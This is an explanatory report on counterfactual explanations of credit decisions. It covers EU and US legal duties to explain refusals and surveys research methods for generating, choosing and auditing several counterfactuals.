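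The Court limited the right of access slightly in March 2026. According to Agence Europe, it ruled that an organisation may refuse a request as abusive if the person makes it only to seek compensation for an alleged GDPR breach. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan has a different purpose.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply when a bank employee makes the final decision after seeing a model's output. The EU's AI Act fills some of this gap. *Article 86*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation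 using the system then has to explain clearly what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were.

An explanation of the main elements would probably have to mention the district if the applicant lost 4 points because of it. But Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals or set a rule for choosing one. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated decisions.

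Going by the wording of the law, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. An amending law published a week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed several parts of the act, but Article 86 is not in any of them.

However, the postponed parts include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. These apply to the systems in Annex III only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

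If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin to apply, the amended act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.) A bank that keeps its present scoring system unchanged could therefore have a defence against an Article 86 request even after December 2027. This makes little difference for a fully automated refusal, because the GDPR right already applies.

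The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on these questions. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also apply to Article 86, because both concern a right to a meaningful explanation. On this view, an explanation must give the person enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Such guidelines would make it harder to leave out the district, but they wouldn't settle whether to tell the applicant about income or debt.

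### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

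In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, explained how the duty to give specific reasons applies when lenders use algorithms. In its view, a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to its model's complexity, and ticking the closest item on a sample form isn't enough if that item wasn't the actual reason. The duty itself comes from existing rules, which the circulars interpret.

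The official commentary on Regulation B is stricter than EU law about omissions. If a factor was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary makes no exception for factors the applicant can't change. If the district lowered our applicant's score by 4 points and was a principal reason, the lender would have to disclose it. A generator set to keep the district fixed would be unsuitable for writing this notice because it would leave the district out.

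The commentary gives lenders more freedom in deciding which reasons are the principal ones. It says that naming more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't prescribe a single method for picking them from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. In either case, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group's average.

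These two methods can disagree. Go back to the loan model with only income and debt, and suppose the applicant falls below the averages by the following numbers of points:

| | Compared with applicants who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 5 |
| Debt | 3 | 2 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason, and the second gives income. With two features, a lender would probably name both. With 20 features and room for about four reasons, the two methods could produce very different lists, and the lender may use either method.

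A list of reasons also contains less information than a counterfactual. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that names income and debt can therefore meet the requirement without telling the applicant that 2 more units of income, or 4 fewer units of debt, would have been enough.

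## Ways of dealing with many counterfactuals

The most direct remedy is to show the applicant more than one counterfactual. If applicants learn that either 2 more units of income or 4 fewer units of debt would have secured the loan, they can choose between them without telling the bank about their circumstances. But nobody can read thousands of alternatives, so the bank or its software still has to pick a few to show.

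### Showing several

*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 33 methods that return several counterfactuals and finds that "diverse" has three meanings. With *diversity in criteria*, each counterfactual balances the criteria differently, so one might stay very close to the applicant while another is further away but more like real approved applicants. With *diversity in feature values*, the counterfactuals lie far apart, so raising income by 2 units and raising it by 20 would count as diverse. With *diversity in actions*, they require different steps, such as earning more or repaying debt.

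Of the 33 methods, 24 aim for counterfactuals with different feature values. Laugel and colleagues doubt that this meets any need of the explanation's reader, except as a stand-in for different actions. They argue that readers must be able to see how the options differ. This is easy with actions but hard with a criterion such as plausibility, because a layperson can't tell from a list of feature values how common that combination is. They make an exception for developers, who can use widely separated counterfactuals to learn where the model's decision boundary runs.

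Many of the methods produce near-duplicates when the user requests more counterfactuals. Ten of the 33 methods don't build diversity into the search, and such methods generally rely on random draws to make the results differ.

One way to keep a list of counterfactuals readable is to limit how many features each one changes. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) does this by copying feature values from pairs of real cases that belong to different classes but differ in at most two features. Suppose two past applicants differed only in their savings, and the bank approved just the one with more. The method gives the new applicant the approved applicant's savings and checks whether the model now approves. Repeating this with many pairs produces a varied list.

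Smyth and Keane tested this on ten datasets. With enough pairs, they found at least one such counterfactual for more than 80% of cases in every dataset. On average, this was almost twice the share they reached with a single pair. The counterfactuals also involved about three times as many different features, but on a credit dataset they still covered only a quarter of the features. A feature that rarely differs within such pairs will rarely appear in the list, so the records of past applicants limit which features a new applicant is told about.

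Few researchers have tested whether people benefit from seeing several counterfactuals. The user studies reviewed in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) all used a single counterfactual to explain a decision. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) compared showing one counterfactual with showing several, in a laboratory study of a loan application scenario with 112 participants. Those who saw several understood the explanation better and were more satisfied with it than those who saw one.

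Bove and colleagues worried that several examples might confuse people who know little about lending or machine learning, so they also tested an interface with features for comparing the examples. Participants' written answers suggested that these features helped, though those answers are weaker evidence than the test scores. If the longer explanations overloaded anyone, the benefits outweighed it on average. But the study compared one example with several, so we can't tell from it at what number the benefit stops. Answering questions about a loan is also easier than planning how to get one, so the benefit may not carry over to planning.

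The result also needs to be replicated, because earlier user tests of counterfactuals had mixed findings. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), in some studies people's familiarity with the subject and the type of feature seemed to matter more than the explanation itself.

A short list is less suitable for contesting a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the number of counterfactuals a person would need grows exponentially with the number of features that the decision-maker perhaps shouldn't have used. Three such features, for example district, sex and nationality, give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Software could test all of them and report only the ones that flip the decision, but that would be a separate search from one meant to find practical advice.

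### Letting the person narrow the search

An applicant can also say what is wrong with a counterfactual and ask for another. Suppose the bank first suggests 2 more units of income, and the applicant replies that they can't get a raise that large. The next search returns 4 units of debt repaid. The applicant can repay only 3 but could earn slightly more, so a third search returns 3 units of debt repaid and half a unit more income. This spares the bank from guessing what the applicant can manage and the applicant from rating the difficulty of every possible change beforehand.

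Some methods instead use the user's preferences about criteria. One reviewed by Laugel and colleagues lets the user rank the criteria, then optimises them in that order. Laugel and colleagues point out that people may find it hard to say how sparse an explanation should be before they have seen any. Rejecting a suggestion is probably easier than ranking sparsity against plausibility.

An applicant who excludes their district from the search because they can't move house won't learn that it lowered their score by 4 points, so anyone who suspects discrimination also needs a search that lets the district change.

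A person can also supply the words they use to think about the features. In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) build such a vocabulary into DiCE. Despite the title, the recipient doesn't have to be an expert. Suppose an applicant calls incomes up to 20 units "low", incomes from 30 to 40 "medium" and incomes from 50 upwards "high", with gradual transitions in between. The method places incomes on a new scale, where every low income is 0, every medium income is 0.5 and every high income is 1. An income of 25 is halfway between low and medium, so its value on this scale is 0.25.

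DiCE then measures the distance from the original input on this scale. A rise from 31 to 39 is a distance of zero, because both incomes are "medium" to this applicant. A rise from 39 to 45 is a distance of 0.25. The aim is to avoid counterfactuals with changes the reader wouldn't notice. Bensalem and colleagues consider such changes deceptive, since the decision may depend on them.

They tested the method on a model that predicts whether a US flight will arrive more than 15 minutes late. With ordinary DiCE, only 30.8% of the counterfactuals contained only noticeable changes, and nearly all the others mixed noticeable and unnoticeable ones. With the vocabulary, the figure was 100%, which the design guarantees.

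The vocabulary also affected which features changed. On the overlap score that Emekçi also used, where 1 means identical sets of changed features, ordinary DiCE and the new version averaged 0.38 for the same model. When Bensalem and colleagues kept ordinary DiCE but switched to a model trained on the vocabulary scale, the score was 0.70. Adding the vocabulary to the search thus changed the explanations more than replacing the model did. The vocabulary is one more setting, although a recipient can understand it more easily than a diversity weight. The experiment used a common-sense vocabulary rather than one from real recipients, and tests with users are still under way.

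### Locking features that have already changed

A program can also narrow the search automatically by preventing each new counterfactual from repeating the previous ones. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the program blocks further changes to the bow tie, so the next counterfactual has to change the hat or the background.

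For a classifier that recognises blond hair, one counterfactual darkened the hair and another altered facial features associated with being male or female. The second showed that the model used a person's apparent sex as a shortcut, a fault that would have been missed if the search had stopped after the first.

To measure the effect of the lock, Bender and colleagues replaced it with ordinary randomness on a set of artificial images. The diversity score dropped from 95.5 to 7.4 out of 100. They also had a simulated user with perfect knowledge use the counterfactuals to correct the model's training data. This removed 93.4% of the model's errors with the lock and 89.9% without it. The lock therefore made the counterfactuals much more diverse but only slightly more useful, at least for this task and this ideal user.

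Locking can hide valid alternatives when they share features. Suppose a bank requires a job and either a guarantor or a home, and the applicant has none of the three. The first search returns a job and a guarantor. If the program locks both, the second search returns nothing, although a job and a home would also work. It would be better to forbid only that combination and leave the job and the guarantor available separately. Several methods that Laugel and colleagues reviewed exclude earlier results in this way, rather than the features those results used.

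### Running several generators and choosing one result

In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) pool the differing counterfactuals returned by nine generators, including DiCE, Growing Spheres and the method of Wachter and colleagues, and then select one. They object to leaving the choice to the user, citing research on choice overload that found people decide better when they have fewer options.

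Their example is a 24-year-old man from the Adult census data. The nine generators returned 82 counterfactuals for him. The selection then had four steps:

1. Remove those that don't change the prediction, which left 77.
2. Remove those that change his race, sex or native country, which left 59.
3. Remove every candidate that another one dominates, which left 13. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.
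4. Pick the candidate closest to an imaginary ideal that combines the best score on each criterion.

The criteria were the distance from the original, the average distance to the nearest real cases, and the share of those cases that the model places in the same class as the counterfactual. The winning counterfactual changed only his capital gains, from 0 to 17,327. (According to the paper, this moves him from the higher income group to the lower one. The labels are probably the wrong way round.)

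Once someone has chosen the criteria, removing dominated candidates requires no judgement about which criterion matters most. The last step does require that judgement, because its result depends on how the program measures distance to the ideal. Suppose four candidates remain for the applicant who is 4 points short, and the program has rescaled two criteria so that, on each, the best score among the four is 0 and the worst is 1.

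| Candidate | Proximity | Plausibility | Sum of the two | Straight-line distance | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly income, some debt | 0.2 | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| Income and debt equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.71** | **0.5** |
| Debt only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the same model and candidates, the same applicant hears mostly about income if the program adds up the two scores, but equally about income and debt if it uses either of the other measures.

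Adding or removing a generator can change the explanation even if its own suggestion never wins, because that suggestion can change the scale used to score the others. If no generator had found the debt-only counterfactual, the scale would run only as far as the three remaining candidates. "Mostly income, some debt" would then score 0.4 on both criteria and win under all three measures.

Stępka and colleagues tried these three distances on four datasets. On German Credit, the selected counterfactuals changed an average of 6.1 features with the sum, 5.0 with the straight-line distance and 4.4 with the largest gap. The selection rule is therefore another setting, besides the settings and seeds of the nine generators.

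The method found an actionable counterfactual for every case in all four datasets, as did DiCE on its own. The method also had the best average rank across seven quality measures. This ranking partly reflects the method's design, because three of the seven measures are its selection criteria and the filters in its first two steps directly improve a fourth.

Stępka and colleagues also simulated users who gave the three criteria different weights. On the Adult data, their selection was the best choice for about 85% of the possible weightings. But the simulated users' preferences depended only on these three scores. A real applicant may prefer repaying debt to changing jobs, which none of the scores measures. Showing this applicant two or three of the 13 remaining candidates would probably help more than finding the best compromise among them.

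### Describing a region instead of a point

A counterfactual normally describes one exact input. If an applicant's income rises as suggested but their savings fall, the explanation no longer covers the case. Ignatiev and colleagues propose *conjunctive counterfactuals*, which divide the features into those to change, those to keep, and those that can take any value. The model gives the new decision to every input that fits the description.

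Recall the model that approves anyone who has both a job and a guarantor, or who owns a home (x₁ and x₂, or x₃). The applicant has only a job. There are two conjunctive counterfactuals:

| Change | Keep | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Get a home (set x₃ to 1) | – | Job and guarantor (x₁ and x₂) |
| Get a guarantor (set x₂ to 1) | Job (x₁ stays at 1) | Home (x₃) |

The first means "set x₃ to 1, whatever x₁ and x₂ are". The second includes the condition that the applicant keeps the job, which an ordinary counterfactual omits. This addresses one of the problems that Barocas and colleagues described, where a person follows the advice but also changes something that needed to stay the same.

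The program finds such a description in two passes. In the first, it starts by allowing every feature to change, then goes through them one at a time, holding each at its present value if the decision could still flip. For this applicant, it can hold the job and then the guarantor, which leaves only the home to change. The altered case has a job and a home but no guarantor. In the second pass, the program checks whether each unchanged feature could take any value without reversing the new decision. Both the job and the guarantor could, so it marks them as free.

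The explanation the program returns can depend on the order in which it goes through the features. If it starts with the home, it can hold that feature at its present value, because a guarantor would still reverse the decision, and it then returns the guarantor instead. Both explanations have a mathematical guarantee, but the order of the columns in the bank's data could determine which one the applicant receives.

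The set of features an applicant must keep unchanged isn't unique either. Suppose a bank requires a home and either a job or a guarantor, and the applicant has a job and a guarantor but no home. "Get a home and keep your job" and "get a home and keep your guarantor" are both correct, but neither mentions the other option.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on the 3,755 predictions described earlier. It finished on all of them, unlike the program that listed every closest counterfactual. For the XGBoost models, the median time was 0.5 seconds. The method also rarely changed more features than ordinary generators did. For XGBoost, it changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases.

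The descriptions were much broader for XGBoost than for neural networks. On average, 58.3% of the features were free in the XGBoost models, compared with 17.4% in the networks. An optional step that moves the altered case further from the boundary raised the networks' average to 22.2%. Even with this step, 11.8% of the network explanations had no free features and so covered only a single point, compared with 0.2% for XGBoost. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and each check may take far longer in a large network.

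The guarantee is hard to use when few features are free. Even after the optional step, a typical explanation of a network's decision named one feature to change and 16 to keep unchanged. If one of the 16 is the applicant's age, the guarantee could end on their next birthday. Like any other counterfactual, the explanation covers only the current model, so retraining could also end the guarantee.

Other methods describe regions by ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500, which suits people who can't control a feature exactly. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested such explanations with 252 people recruited online. Each participant saw a series of loan decisions with explanations that gave either ranges or single values, presented as numbers, text or graphics. They then answered twelve questions about what would happen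 to an application.

The participants who saw ranges answered more questions correctly, felt they understood the system better and were more confident in their answers. The format of the explanation (numbers, text or graphics) didn't significantly affect understanding, though it affected how long people took. VanNostrand and colleagues also found that participants who felt surer of their understanding tended to do better, so the ranges don't seem to have created false confidence.

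This is good evidence that ranges help people predict a model's decisions. But the loan model had only four features (the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the term), and reading four ranges is much easier than keeping track of 16 features that must not change. The study also didn't test whether people choose better when they see several regions. An applicant who sees only a range for income still doesn't learn about debt.

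### Publishing the generator, its settings and the seed

Whichever method a bank uses, it can fix the generator, the settings and a rule for the seed in advance, and publish them. The appendix of Ignatiev and colleagues' paper shows how much detail this takes. For DiCE, it gives the version number, the type of search, the number of samples, the sparsity parameter and the formula for the seed. For Growing Spheres, it gives the exact version of the code, since later edits could change the results. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, it lists the software package and version, the five values of λ that the program tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, and the target probability.

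The version of DiCE matters as much as the settings, because some of its search methods ignore the diversity weight. A bank could publish that weight without knowing that its search method ignores it, and only someone with the same code could find out.

With these details and access to the model, an auditor could rerun the search for any applicant and compare the result with the explanation the bank sent. A mismatch would suggest that the bank had broken its own rule, for instance by trying several seeds and keeping the most convenient result. The auditor could also check whether the bank used the same settings for everyone, which would help detect the kind of unfairness that Goethals and colleagues describe, where one group gets practical suggestions and another gets nearly impossible ones.

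The bank still chooses the rule. Before publishing it, the bank could try a hundred combinations of settings on past applicants and adopt the one whose explanations mention the applicants' district least often. Every explanation would be true and repeatable, and the auditor would find no mismatch. To detect this, the auditor would have to run the search with other settings and seeds and count how often the district appears.

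For the same reason, the counterfactual that a published procedure returns shouldn't be the only one that counts in a dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that a person may challenge a decision on the basis of a change that would have reversed it, even when a smaller change would have done the same. This holds if the rules don't allow the feature concerned and the decision depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. Suppose the bank's generator, run exactly as published, returns 2 more units of income as the nearest change. The applicant could still complain about the district, because an address elsewhere would also have secured the loan.
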